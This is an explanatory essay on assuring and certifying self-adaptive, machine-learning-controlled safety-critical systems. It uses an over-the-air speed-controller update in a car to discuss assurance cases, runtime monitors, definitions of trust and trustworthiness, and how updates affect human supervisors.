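# Trust in self-adaptive AI-controlled safety-critical systems: what it means as a design requirement and how it might be assured

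## What is a self-adaptive safety-critical system, and why is it hard to certify?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people. Examples include flight controls, railway signals, infusion pumps and anti-lock brakes, all of which now depend on software. Some safety-critical systems are also self-adaptive, meaning that they change their own parameters, structure or behaviour during operation in response to their own condition or surroundings. For example, a warehouse robot might lower its top speed as its brakes wear, or a drone might rearrange its navigation software after losing a satellite signal.

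The motive for self-adaptation is mostly practical. *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) explains that operators of a large system have to keep adjusting it as conditions and requirements change, which takes time and money. A system that makes some of these adjustments itself can keep working with fewer interventions. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) cites a large 2023 survey as evidence that companies widely use architecture-based adaptation, in which the software keeps a model of its own components and uses it to rearrange them.

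Before such a system can be used where lives depend on it, a regulator or an independent assessor has to accept evidence that it is safe enough. In aviation, rail and the car industry, detailed standards govern what counts as evidence. Certification, in the broad sense, is this acceptance. It happens on a certain date and is based on tests and analyses of a particular design, but a self-adaptive system is meant to depart from that design afterwards. This causes much of the difficulty. Components that have learned their behaviour from data also make the usual safety arguments harder to apply, even when those components no longer change.

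A car's speed might be controlled by a neural network that takes in camera and radar data, the map and the speed limit, and outputs a target speed. A supplier trains the network and occasionally releases a new version, which the car downloads overnight. Neither the owner nor the car maker can tell from the new version's millions of numerical weights what it will do on a wet bend. Before the morning's drive, the car has to accept the new version, reject it, or hold it back for more checks.

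### The adaptation loop

Researchers divide a self-adaptive system into two parts. The managed system does the work, which in the example is driving. The adaptation controller watches the managed system and changes it. *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021) describes the controller as a feedback loop with four functions (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge, usually abbreviated as MAPE-K.

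In the car, the monitoring function might collect data that did not exist when engineers designed the vehicle, such as measured stopping distances, the state of the sensors, the weather, and the arrival of version 8 of the speed controller. The analysis function compares these data with the adaptation goals, which are usually qualities such as performance, reliability or cost, and checks whether the current configuration still meets them. If it does not, or if a better one may be available, the planning function draws up a plan, which could be to keep version 7, activate version 8, or keep version 7 with a lower top speed. The execution function carries out any change, preferably while the car is parked. All four functions read from and write to the shared knowledge, which holds models of the car and the road, the limits that engineers have set, and a record of what happened after earlier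 changes. When no configuration meets the goals, the loop should at least let the system degrade gracefully, for instance by slowing down and pulling over.

Hezavehi and colleagues observe that this arrangement blurs the old divide between development, which engineers do beforehand, and operation. They describe a self-adaptive system as only temporarily complete, with some of its configuration left open. Certification takes place between development and operation, when an assessor examines what the engineers have finished, but the engineers have deliberately left part of a self-adaptive system unfinished.

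### Which changes can a designer foresee?

How hard a self-adaptive system is to certify depends on what it can change. The mildest case is parameter tuning, in which the controller adjusts a value, such as the following distance to the car ahead, within a fixed structure. The designer sets the permitted range and so can state in advance everything the controller can do. Testing all of it is much harder, because ten parameters with ten settings each give ten billion combinations.

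A controller may also switch between prepared configurations, such as one for motorways, one for towns and one for driving with a damaged radar. A designer can list all the configurations, but the list must also include the switches between them. Six configurations allow thirty different switches, and a configuration that is safe once it is running may be dangerous to enter at 100 km/h in the middle of a bend.

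Online learning is learning that continues after a system is deployed. In a car, for example, the designer chooses the learning rule, but the resulting behaviour depends on the roads that car drives, so two cars that left the factory identical may behave differently after a month. Nobody can list these behaviours in advance, and the designer can at most bound them by limiting the system's outputs.

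A frozen model, by contrast, stays the same until its maker releases a new version. The supplier can foresee that change because it has version 8 before release and can test it as a fixed object. The engineers who argued for the car's safety two years earlier could not, and the car receives only the file and whatever the supplier sends with it. Strictly speaking, an update from outside is part of self-adaptation only when the car's own adaptation controller decides whether and when the new version drives.

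A system might also revise its own goals, not just the means of reaching them. In *Closing the gaps*, a report on the safety of automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) rule this out for safety-related tasks in open environments, because it adds further uncertainty about whether the changing goals remain appropriate. For example, a car may change how it keeps to a safe speed, but it may not drop the goal of doing so. This exclusion seems right, and it also keeps the problem manageable.

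Hezavehi and colleagues asked 51 researchers in the field whether self-adaptive systems can deal only with changes that somebody anticipated. Fifteen (29%) agreed, explaining that a system cannot monitor for something nobody thought of, or cannot handle what nobody built it to handle. The other 36 (71%) thought that a system could cope with at least some unanticipated change, most often by learning or by evolving new plans from old ones. Several of them argued more from principle than from experience, and one conceded that the field had not yet fully reached the goal. Even if the majority is right, a safety assessor needs grounds to believe that the system will cope safely, and a plan newly generated by a genetic algorithm does not provide them. Three respondents suggested a default fail-safe action instead. This is over-cautious, as Hezavehi and colleagues point out, but an engineer can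 examine it in advance. Fallback controllers are based on the same idea.

### What an assurance case looks like

In many industries, assessors examine a document called an assurance case. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines this as a reasoned argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. A safety case is an assurance case that concludes the system is acceptably safe. It needs the argument to explain what evidence such as test reports shows, and the evidence to support the argument's claims.

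Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing such an argument as a diagram. A goal is a claim about the system. Engineers break it into smaller goals until each can be supported directly by a piece of evidence, which GSN calls a "solution". A strategy explains how the smaller goals together support the larger one, and a context states the scope within which a goal holds. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes a simpler relative, the claim tree, that serves the same purpose. According to the Safety Critical Systems Club's *What is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)?*, companies that use GSN find that developers, assessors and authorities understand the argument better and reach agreement sooner. This is plausible but only a testimonial, since the club gives no figures and hosts the working group that maintains the notation.

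A small case for the car, with invented details, could run like this:

- Goal 1: The speed-control component never commands a speed from which the car could not stop within the stretch of road that its sensors cover.
- Context: Version 7 of the component; public roads with lane markings, dry or wet; no snow or ice; up to 110 km/h.
- Strategy: Argue separately over each way in which the component could come to command an unsafe speed.
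- Goal 2: With correct sensor data, the commanded speed stays within the stopping limit. Evidence: test-track results and simulation runs.
- Goal 3: A faulty sensor does not lead to an excessive speed. Evidence: tests in which engineers fed in false sensor readings.
- Goal 4: When the car leaves the conditions given in the context, it slows down and hands over or stops. Evidence: tests of the runtime monitor.

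The operating conditions, listed in the sketch's context, are the environments and situations for which engineers have argued that the system is safe. A runtime monitor checks the running system against stated limits or predictions. It might compare road temperature with a threshold for ice, or the commanded speed with a stopping distance that it calculates by a simple formula. Without such a monitor, the case would hold only as long as the car happened to stay on the kinds of road the case covers.

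### The 4+1 principles and machine learning

Engineers had largely agreed on what a software safety argument must establish well before they began to put neural networks in cars. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly compared the standards for aircraft, railways and road vehicles and found the same few principles expressed in different terms. They are called the "4+1" principles because there are four, plus a fifth that applies to all the others. Burton and McDermid's analysis of where uncertainty enters automated driving helps to show why each principle is harder to satisfy when software has learned its behaviour from examples.

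Engineers must first write safety requirements that address how the software could contribute to a hazard. One example from Hawkins and colleagues is "key bounce" in infusion pumps, where the software reads one keystroke as several, so a rate of 10 mL per hour becomes 100. Once someone has identified that fault, the requirement against it is easy to write. "Drive at a safe speed" is harder to specify. Burton and McDermid use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have managed to specify. They attribute it to the unpredictability of the environment, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from a person who understood the context to a machine that does not. A human driver slows down outside a school at home time without consulting a rule. Engineers have to turn that habit, and many others like it, into requirements,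 and it is not obvious when the list is complete.

The second principle is that the intent of the requirements must survive as engineers break them down into detail. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The high-level requirement that spoilers and thrust reversers must not deploy in the air was sound. However, the detailed software requirements defined "on the ground" as a weight of more than 12 tons on each main landing gear or, for the spoilers only, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked to the right, with its weight on one side, and the wheel on the runway slid over the water without spinning up. The software met its specification, so the braking systems did not activate, and two of the 70 people on board died. Engineers could trace this failure to a line in the specification, but a neural network has training data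 in place of detailed requirements. To judge whether those data cover the intent, engineers need a sufficiently complete model of the environment in which the car will drive, and Burton and McDermid list that model among the things that are uncertain.

Someone must then show that the software satisfies its requirements. Hawkins and colleagues cite NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999, probably because a software error shut down its descent engines too early. Inadequate testing contributed. They recommend combining techniques because each has limits, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also hold that testing is insufficient on its own. Machine learning makes each test less informative. If ordinary code handles a wet road at 80 km/h, a tester who can read the code will often have reason to expect the same at 81. Burton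 and McDermid warn that learned functions can lack robustness and that a system may behave differently on similar inputs, so each successful test is evidence about a narrower range of conditions.

Software can meet every requirement and still do something dangerous that no requirement mentions, so engineers must also identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the design itself introduces. For example, soon after a Boeing 777 left Perth on 1 August 2005, its crew faced spurious indications and dangerous autopilot activity. One of the aircraft's accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it and used a backup. When the backup also failed, the software went back to the first one, because after a shutdown and restart it no longer recorded that accelerometer as faulty. Systematic analysis of the design might have uncovered this. A trained network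 contains few design decisions that an analyst could question in the same way, so the analyst has to look instead for outside situations that expose its weaknesses. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that can arise without any component breaking, calls these triggering conditions. Under the standard, developers must find as many as they can, deal with them, and argue that the unknown rest are sufficiently unlikely. Burton and McDermid object that an unknown remainder is inevitable in complex automated systems, and that the standard offers no guidance on setting a numerical limit for it.

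The "+1" principle requires confidence in all this to be proportionate to the software's contribution to risk. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, an independent hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one, so the software needed less evidence than it would have alone. The primary flight computer of the 777 has no such backup, and its developers had to supply triple redundancy and mathematical proofs, among much else. A speed controller with no independent check would also need this higher level of assurance. But the principle assumes that more work produces more confidence. With a learned component, another million kilometres of driving may add little if nobody knows whether they included the situations that matter. Burton and McDermid call this assurance uncertainty, which is doubt about the evidence, about the reasoning that connects it to the claim, or about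 whether the claim was the right one.

### What change during operation adds

Suppose version 8 now replaces version 7, the component considered so far. The top goal of the small safety case is still desirable, but its context names version 7, and the test-track results and the tests with false sensor readings all come from version 7. The case therefore does not support its conclusion for version 8. The old results may well count for something, since the supplier probably built version 8 from version 7, but the case contains no argument about how much. The assessor also cannot assume that only the numbers need updating. If version 8 relies more heavily on the map than version 7 did, an outdated map has become a hazard, and the list of hazards under the strategy is incomplete.

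Burton and McDermid's definition of assurance uncertainty also covers this situation, since it recognises that an argument may stop being valid as the system, its environment or society's tolerance of risk changes. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, lists adaptation with probabilistic behaviour, dependence on data and limited explainability as features that challenge traditional assurance methods. Adaptation can invalidate a case that was sound when it was built, whereas the other three make it hard to build a sound case at all.

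The adaptation controller is an additional piece of software that can itself cause an accident, by misreading a sensor, choosing the wrong configuration, or making the right change at the wrong moment. The case therefore needs goals about each configuration, the moves between configurations, and the controller's choices. The Boeing 777 incident involved a very simple adaptation, without machine learning, in which the inertial unit dropped a failed sensor and continued with a backup. The problem was in the loop's shared knowledge, because the record of the sensor's failure did not survive a restart.

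Responsibility becomes less clear as well. In *Engineering Future Critical CPSs with Trustworthy GenAI Across the Lifecycle*, Bucaioni, Cicchetti and colleagues (2025) name two foundations of certification: a responsible human behind every engineering decision, and verification by experts who took no part in the design. They are writing about AI that helps to write software, but an adaptation controller raises the same difficulty. When it activates a new version, no engineer makes that decision and no independent expert reviews it. A person could approve the controller's rule for making such decisions in advance, and that may be the best available substitute, provided the rule is simple enough for that person to understand.

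Runtime monitors solve part of the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives monitoring the task of ensuring that design-time assumptions remain valid throughout the system's life. This works fairly well for assumptions about the road, because a thermometer can detect that the car has left its operating conditions whichever version is in control. It works less well for assumptions about the component, because a monitor can detect that version 8 has commanded too high a speed only once version 8 is already controlling the moving car. A monitor also measures only what its designers thought worth measuring, as the minority in Hezavehi and colleagues' survey complained.

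The same survey is the best available evidence of how experts in the field view these difficulties. The researchers surveyed 51 people, whom they recruited at the main self-adaptive systems conferences of 2019, at a seminar in Japan in January 2020, and by email. When asked why uncertainty is hard to handle in safety-critical self-adaptive systems, with self-driving cars as the example, 44 respondents (86%) chose "providing assurances", the most common answer.

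Respondents could select any number of the listed challenges and were not asked to rank them, so the 86% figure measures how many regard assurance as an open problem. More than half also selected each of the other challenges, which were scaling adaptation up, making it proactive, and integrating machine learning into it. The convenience sample consisted entirely of researchers, from PhD students to full professors, with no certifiers or regulators. The survey also predates most of the present use of AI in vehicles. Still, the respondents have some professional interest in the success of self-adaptation, and seven of them added comments urging caution about using it in safety-critical systems at all.

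In an earlier stage of the survey, which used a separate questionnaire, 39 participants reported using some method to show that their systems meet their requirements under uncertainty. Formal methods, which prove properties of a model mathematically, were the most common, and simulation was noticeably less common. Most of the 39 did not state whether they apply their method before deployment, during operation or both.

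## What does trust mean here, and can it be a requirement?

When version 8 of the speed controller arrives overnight, several parties are about to rely on it. The adaptation controller determines whether version 8 will control the car's speed, and the owner will sit behind the wheel in the morning. The authority that approved the car has accepted that such updates happen. A pedestrian at a crossing will also rely on version 8 without having heard of it.

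People call all of these trust, and demands for trust are common in policy documents. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), written for a US defence research institute, collects examples, including a 2016 national research plan that called for systems "trusted by their users". An engineer given that phrase as a requirement has to know what would count as meeting it.

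### From goodwill to accepted dependence

Much of the philosophical discussion of trust goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which separates trusting people from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had never depended on his goodwill. Someone who trusts another person does depend on that person's goodwill and is vulnerable to its limits. Baier also describes a food shop where someone has poisoned goods on the shelves. Customers who keep buying there because they have no choice, or because they count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off, still rely on others but no longer trust them.

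Baier then describes trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. B normally has some discretion in looking after C, and can fail by doing too much as well as too little. For example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has been untrustworthy as a babysitter, even if she meant well.

A speed controller has no goodwill, so on Baier's account neither the driver nor another machine can trust it. The three-place form still applies to machines, though, and engineers can use it. The adaptation controller lets version 8 choose the speed within limits. If version 8 also began to influence the steering because this made the ride smoother, it would exceed what the engineers had entrusted to it, even if no accident followed. The pedestrian poses no problem for Baier either, because Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, denies that trust has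 to begin with a voluntary act of acceptance or that the truster must have thought of betrayal.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Partha Dasgupta holds that trust matters before one can monitor what others do. In *Trust as a Commodity*, he also treats reputation as a capital asset that people invest in. Neither idea requires goodwill. The point about timing fits the car well, since the adaptation controller has to commit to version 8 before it can monitor how version 8 drives. The point about reputation applies less easily because version 8 has no track record of its own, although its supplier has a reputation to lose.

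If we need trust where we cannot monitor, better monitoring reduces the need for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. Fitting a car with runtime monitors is then an attempt to rely on it with less trust, as Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend for AI components.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. This attitude guides people's reliance on systems that are too complex for anyone to understand completely. It rests on what the system does (performance), how it works (process) and what its makers built it for (purpose). An adaptation controller can store information about all three for version 8, but it has no attitude for that information to shape.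 At most, it has a rule that turns the information into a decision.

Computer scientists have mostly been willing to define trust without requiring an attitude. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust*, worked out a formal account for artificial agents and held that it also applies to inanimate objects. Singh (2011), in *Trust as Dependence*, treats each connection between two software agents as the trust they place in each other. For systems that manage themselves, McCann, de Lemos and colleagues (2006), in *Can self-managed systems be trusted?*, define trust as one system's reliance on some properties of another, which they also call accepted dependence. It ranges from total dependence, where the failure of one system may bring down the other, to complete independence. Because it always concerns particular properties, the adaptation controller might depend on version 8 to respond within 50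 milliseconds but not to notice ice.

Under this definition, some adaptations do not affect trust. McCann and colleagues give the example of a cash machine that reconfigures itself to keep dispensing money after its printer fails. A customer who came for money can still depend on it. If the machine instead lowers its withdrawal limit because fraud has increased, a customer who needs a larger sum can no longer depend on it. In the car, switching to a spare processor resembles the printer case, and activating version 8 resembles the new limit. McCann and colleagues also point out that a system that can handle the unexpected may be less predictable as a result, and predictability is one of the main grounds for depending on it. They suggest imposing safety margins, so that engineers need not predict everything the system does as long as it stays within known bounds.

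### Definitions in several parts

Accepted dependence leaves open which properties matter. Steghöfer, Kiefhaber and colleagues (2010), in *Trustworthy Organic Computing Systems*, answer this for systems of many adaptable components that organise themselves while running. They define trust by six facets. Applied to the car, these are:

- Functional correctness: the system meets its functional specification as long as nothing unexpected disturbs its environment. On a clear road, version 8 commands the speeds that its specification calls for.
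- Safety: the system cannot enter a state or produce an output that may harm its users, itself or its surroundings. Version 8 cannot command a speed from which the car could not stop in time.
- Security: nobody can use a weakness in the system to disclose private data, alter data without permission or act in another's name. An attacker cannot pass off a different file as version 8.
- Reliability: the system stays available for a stated period despite disturbances or partial failure, as measured for instance by the mean time between failures. Version 8 keeps working when one camera drops out.
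- Credibility: a partner is believed able and willing to cooperate as desired, and the system communicates with its user consistently and transparently. A neighbouring car that reports a clear road is telling the truth.
- Usability: people can use the interface efficiently, effectively and with satisfaction, and it respects their control and privacy. The driver can see which version is in charge and can refuse it.

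Usability is the only aspect of trust that strictly requires a person. One machine can hold evidence about another's correctness, safety, security and reliability, and researchers on multi-agent systems developed the concept of credibility largely to deal with software agents that do not deliver the services they offer.

This list is a useful checklist but an odd definition of trust. Most of the facets, such as functional correctness, are qualities that a system has or lacks regardless of who is judging it, whereas credibility begins as a belief about a partner. The same paper by Steghöfer and colleagues describes trust as subjective, context-dependent and not transitive. For example, the owner may trust the car maker, and the car maker may trust the supplier, while the owner distrusts the supplier.

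The parts of such a list can also conflict. *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020) uses a longer list, which adds privacy, maintainability, and ethical and legal compliance among others, and warns that safety and security may support or exclude each other. Suppose version 8 closes a hole that attackers already exploit, but has not been tested on the road. There is then a security reason to activate it tonight and a safety reason to wait. Somebody has to decide which reason takes priority, and a single numerical trust score would only hide that they had made this choice.

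Interest in trust between machines comes mainly from systems that have to cooperate. In *Predictive Runtime Simulation for Building Trust in Cooperative Autonomous Systems*, Cioroaica, Schneider and colleagues (2019) expect autonomous systems to interact with each other, with traffic infrastructure and with cloud services. They argue that the full potential of these systems depends on an adequate notion of trust and on means to maintain it. Papadopoulos and Esterle observe in *Situational Trust in Self-aware Collaborating Systems* that engineers often hard-code this trust before deployment. This works for partners the engineers know about, but it cannot work for a component that did not exist when they wrote the code, unless they included a rule for judging newcomers.

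### Trust and trustworthiness

*Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) removes the oddity by defining trust and trustworthiness separately, both in terms of a user *u*, a system *s* and a scenario *r*. Trust is a state of *u*, who believes that *s* will behave as expected in *r*, where *r* involves some risk and uncertainty. Trustworthiness is a property of *s*, which is trustworthy in *r* if it satisfies *u*'s requirements for *r*, and trustworthy without qualification if it does so in every scenario within its operating conditions.

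Trust and trustworthiness can therefore change at different times. When the car replaces version 7 with version 8 at three in the morning, its trustworthiness may go up or down, but the owner is asleep and trusts it as much as before.

This definition has two problems in a safety-critical system. Its requirements come from the user, but the pedestrian has requirements too, and since nobody will ask her what they are, an authority has to set some of them on her behalf. The definition is also all or nothing, so a single wet bend that version 8 takes too fast makes the whole car untrustworthy. Meeting every requirement is a reasonable ideal, but no assessor could ever confirm that a car does so.

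Tate instead defines trustworthiness as a matter of degree. A system is trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well and dependably avoids undesirable behaviour when people use it correctly, and to the extent that the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly. Tate's example of a system that fails the second condition is a self-driving car that sometimes needs its operator to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. Such a car cannot be trustworthy, however good its software is, because people are very bad at watching a task they otherwise have no part in.

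### Can engineers build trust in?

Tate thinks trust cannot be a design requirement, although executives and consultants often say that developers must "build in" trust. A watchmaker can build accuracy into a watch without involving anyone else, but trust depends on the people who do the trusting, and they differ in their priorities and in the evidence they find convincing. For a self-driving car, Tate lists federal, state and local governments, passengers, other road users, insurers, consumer groups, and the companies that make, maintain and run the cars. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that its own president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. This was irrelevant to regulators, but it may well have reassured passengers, and nothing in the aircraft's design could have replaced it.

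Philosophers have a different reason for doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes it as widely accepted that trust is not merely the kind of reliance we place on chairs and the weather. If the difference is goodwill, as Baier holds, then a speed controller can be relied on but not trusted. It can be extremely reliable, and a driver can sensibly depend on it, but it cannot betray anyone. But a supplier who knew that version 8 misjudged wet bends and released it anyway would have betrayed the people who counted on its care. On this view, trust properly concerns the supplier and its engineers, and talk of trusting the software makes it easier to forget them.

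Some philosophers don't accept such a moral reading, since we also trust colleagues to do a good job without depending on their moral qualities. But even without the goodwill condition, trust would still be something the driver has rather than a property of the software.

The objection therefore succeeds against a requirement such as "the driver shall trust the car", which is really a requirement on the driver, but not against a requirement for trustworthiness. Putzer and Wozniak insist that engineers must build trustworthiness into a product at design time and then prove it, although they cannot implement it directly, because it emerges from their methods and from how they implement everything else. This does not contradict Tate's position, which is about attitudes rather than properties of a system. Tate does differ from them in counting correct use by people as part of trustworthiness,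 which means that developers cannot achieve even trustworthiness by themselves. They have to try the system out with its users, often by trial and error.

The objection does not apply to reliance either. Engineers decide when one component of the car depends on another, and authorities decide when the public may depend on the car, even though nobody can specify what the driver feels. Tate proposes replacing general talk of trust with statements that, for particular stakeholders, certain evidence supports an argument for a claim at a given level of confidence. Such a statement is testable, but it lacks a condition for ending reliance, which a requirement on a changing system needs. A complete requirement would specify who relies on what, for which task, in which conditions, on what evidence, and when the reliance must stop. "Reliance requirement" would be a more accurate name for this, but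 the choice of name does not affect the engineering.

### A trust requirement for the car

No test could show that a car had failed to meet a requirement such as "The vehicle shall use only trustworthy speed-control components and shall maintain the driver's trust at all times." Any version of a component that caused a crash would be judged untrustworthy in hindsight, and "at all times" would require the driver to keep trusting a car that had just braked for no reason.

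A testable version, with invented figures, could look like this:

- Who relies: the adaptation controller, when it chooses which version drives.
- On what, and for which task: version 8 of the speed-control component, which the car identifies by its digital fingerprint, to command only speeds from which the car can stop within the stretch of road that its sensors cover.
- In which conditions: the operating conditions in the car's safety case, which exclude snow and ice.
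- On what evidence: version 8 has processed the sensor data from 10,000 recorded journeys, which an independent assessor chose and the supplier never saw, without once exceeding the stopping limit. The supplier has also repeated the tests with false sensor readings on version 8 itself.
- When reliance stops: as soon as a commanded speed exceeds the stopping limit, the road temperature falls below 3°C, or the runtime monitor fails. The fallback controller then takes over within half a second, and version 8 stays off until an engineer has released it again.

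A tester can try to make the car violate each part of this requirement. She can alter one byte of the file and see whether the car still accepts it, cool the temperature sensor, or disconnect the monitor and time the handover. Liebherr and colleagues note more generally that how precisely anyone can measure trustworthiness depends on how detailed the requirements are.

Version 8 could meet the requirement and still be unsafe. If the 10,000 journeys are independent and representative of those the cars will make, and version 8 passes them all, we can be 95% confident that it breaks the limit on fewer than about 3 journeys in 10,000. At that rate, a fleet of 50,000 cars that each make two journeys a day could break the limit up to 30 times a day. Whether this is acceptable depends on how well the fallback controller deals with these breaches, and on a judgement about risk that engineers cannot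 make alone. But because the requirement specifies 10,000 journeys instead of just asking for a "trustworthy" system, people can debate whether that number is right.

Somebody also has to check that the parts together support the conclusion. Deng, Chen and colleagues, in *Trustworthiness Derivation Tree*, break trustworthiness down much as GSN breaks down a goal, but they write each step as a logical rule so that a program can test whether the evidence suffices. In their worked example, the program could not verify that a list of negative cases existed. It therefore could not derive the claim that the developers had treated such cases appropriately, or any of the claims above it, including trustworthiness itself. Deng and colleagues have piloted the method in more than a dozen software projects and report that it exposed some subtle problems. However, the program checks only the inference,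 so it will report no gap if the engineers forgot that version 8 relies on the map.

Other parties besides the adaptation controller rely on version 8, and each needs its own requirement. The authority might rely on the car maker to keep unsuitable versions off the road. Audit records would serve as evidence, and approval would lapse after a serious accident. A requirement for the driver is harder to write because it depends on predicting what people will do.

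### Calibrated trust

The usual aim is for the driver to have calibrated trust. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, describe this for highly automated driving as trust that corresponds exactly to what the system can do and how it actually performs. More trust is therefore not always better. Lee and See distinguish misuse, in which people rely on automation in ways that violate its critical assumptions, from disuse, in which they reject what it can do. Reading email on an icy road while version 7 controls the speed is misuse, and switching it off on a dry motorway, where it does better than the driver, is disuse. Reliance is also often a matter of degree, as when a driver leaves the component on but keeps one foot over the brake.

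Researchers have to measure trust to find out whether it is calibrated. Liebherr and colleagues sort the methods into questionnaires, observed behaviour and bodily signals such as heart rate, skin conductance or gaze. In one common questionnaire, people rate twelve statements, such as "The system is deceptive", from 1 to 7. Questionnaires work best before and after a drive, since answering one during the drive would disturb it. Behaviour, such as how quickly someone reacts, can be observed only during use. Two common questionnaires are only weakly related to each other, so they may not measure the same thing.

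Measuring how much people trust a system does not show whether their trust is calibrated. According to Liebherr and colleagues, researchers most often assess calibration by comparing groups. If people trust a good system more than a poor one, their trust is at least ordered correctly. But if drivers' trust averages 5 out of 7 for version 7 and 6 for a better version 8, the comparison can't show whether they trust both far too much or too little. A second method tracks whether trust changes as the system's trustworthiness changes. A third compares what people did with what they ideally should have done, for instance whether they braked when the car was about to go too fast. This last method seems clearly the best for a safety argument, because it measures actions that prevent accidents rather than questionnaire answers.

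### How people respond when the system changes

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), the best-known study of updates, looked at people who make decisions with the help of an AI system and learn from experience when to rely on it. An update that makes the system more accurate can make the team perform worse, because the system now makes errors in cases where the person has learned not to expect them. Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible to the extent that it fits the user's earlier experience.

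A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Over 1,000 wet bends, version 7 sets too high a speed on 100, all of them sharp bends after a crest. The driver has noticed this and brakes herself each time, so she corrects every error. Version 8 is too fast on only 50 bends. Ten of these are sharp bends that version 7 also got wrong, and the driver still brakes on them. The other 40 are gentle bends under trees, where version 7 was always right and the driver has stopped paying attention, so she misses these errors. The component's accuracy has risen from 90% to 95%, but the number of uncorrected errors has risen from 0 to 40.

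Bansal and colleagues then tested whether ordinary machine learning avoids such new errors. On three high-stakes classification tasks, the algorithms of the time did not produce compatible updates. They changed the retraining objective to penalise new errors, which lets developers choose how much accuracy to trade for compatibility. Today's models are much stronger, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current one would introduce new errors. But the problem can arise whenever a person has learned a pattern of failures and an update changes it. Greater accuracy does not remove the problem, and if failures become rare, the driver has fewer chances to learn the new pattern before a serious one occurs.

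An average over all users can hide part of the harm. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* that an update can improve a system's performance and still hurt performance for individual users. They seek a better trade-off by taking individual users into account. In the example, version 8 would most harm a driver who lives in a forest. Tailoring the component to each driver might help her, but it would leave the car maker with thousands of versions that the assessor has not seen. For a safety-critical component, a slightly less accurate update that keeps the old strengths for everyone seems the better choice.

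Other experiments have varied an automated system's reliability and measured the effect on trust. In the studies that Liebherr and colleagues review, trust fell more when reliability dropped than it rose when reliability improved by a comparable amount. Users tended to trust a system even more than before once it had recovered from a brief, minor lapse, but not after a brief, serious one. False alarms reduced trust more than missed events did.

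The result on false alarms complicates the design of runtime monitors. Suppose a monitor warns the driver whenever version 8 might be too fast. A cautious setting misses little but produces many false alarms, which drivers resent most. They may start to ignore the warnings or switch the component off. An engineer who considers only the monitor would choose the cautious setting, which could make the car as a whole less safe.

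Explaining a change to users may not keep their trust in step with it. Liebherr and colleagues describe how trust in a system that explains itself might develop. Users begin cautiously, become more trusting after an effective first explanation, and may later meet a surprise that the explanation did not prepare them for. This is a notional view, not a measured result. Tate holds that an explanation is useful precisely when it improves appropriate reliance or gives some stakeholder more confidence in a claim. If the car displayed the message "Your speed control has been improved for wet roads" in the morning, it could fail this test by raising the driver's trust on every wet road, including the bends under the trees. "Take more care on gentle bends under trees than you did last week" would be better, but the supplier can write it only after comparing the errors of the two versions.

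It is also uncertain how far laboratory findings apply to driving on the road. Tate recalls AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice, they raised costs without improving detection, and some patients did worse. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Drivers who know their attention is being monitored in a simulator may supervise much better than they would on the way to work. In 2019, Kraus et al. still described research on the psychological processes behind calibration as rather scarce. The evidence about updates comes from classification tasks, and reviewing a classification is very different from supervising a moving car from inside it.

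### Counting on a human supervisor

A car maker might still argue that version 8 needs less evidence because the driver supervises it. That argument depends on the driver noticing when version 8 goes wrong and reacting in time. Any evidence the car maker has that drivers do this comes from version 7, and Bansal and colleagues' work suggests that this evidence may not hold for version 8, even if version 8 is better. If the safety case relies on the driver, the update can therefore make the evidence about the driver out of date, as well as the evidence about the component.

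This makes the driver's requirement specific enough to test. The supplier would have to report the overall accuracy and the situations that version 7 handled correctly but version 8 does not. Drivers who had used version 7 for at least a month would then try version 8 in a simulator that includes those situations, and at least, say, 95 out of 100 would have to slow the car down in time. If fewer did, the car maker could not rely on drivers to supervise version 8 in those situations, so it would have to stay off or drive under a lower speed limit there. Drivers would probably perform better in the simulator than on the road.

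It would also be expensive. A supplier that releases an update every month could hardly run a trial with a hundred experienced drivers each time, and a component that learned continuously would change before a trial could finish. The car maker can limit the cost by reserving such trials for updates that introduce new errors in dangerous situations. For other updates, and for any component that changes faster than people can get used to it, it is prudent to assume that the driver will not catch the new errors. The car then needs protection that does not depend on the driver's attention, though that attention may still help.

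## Which ethical principles apply, and how can they be argued for?

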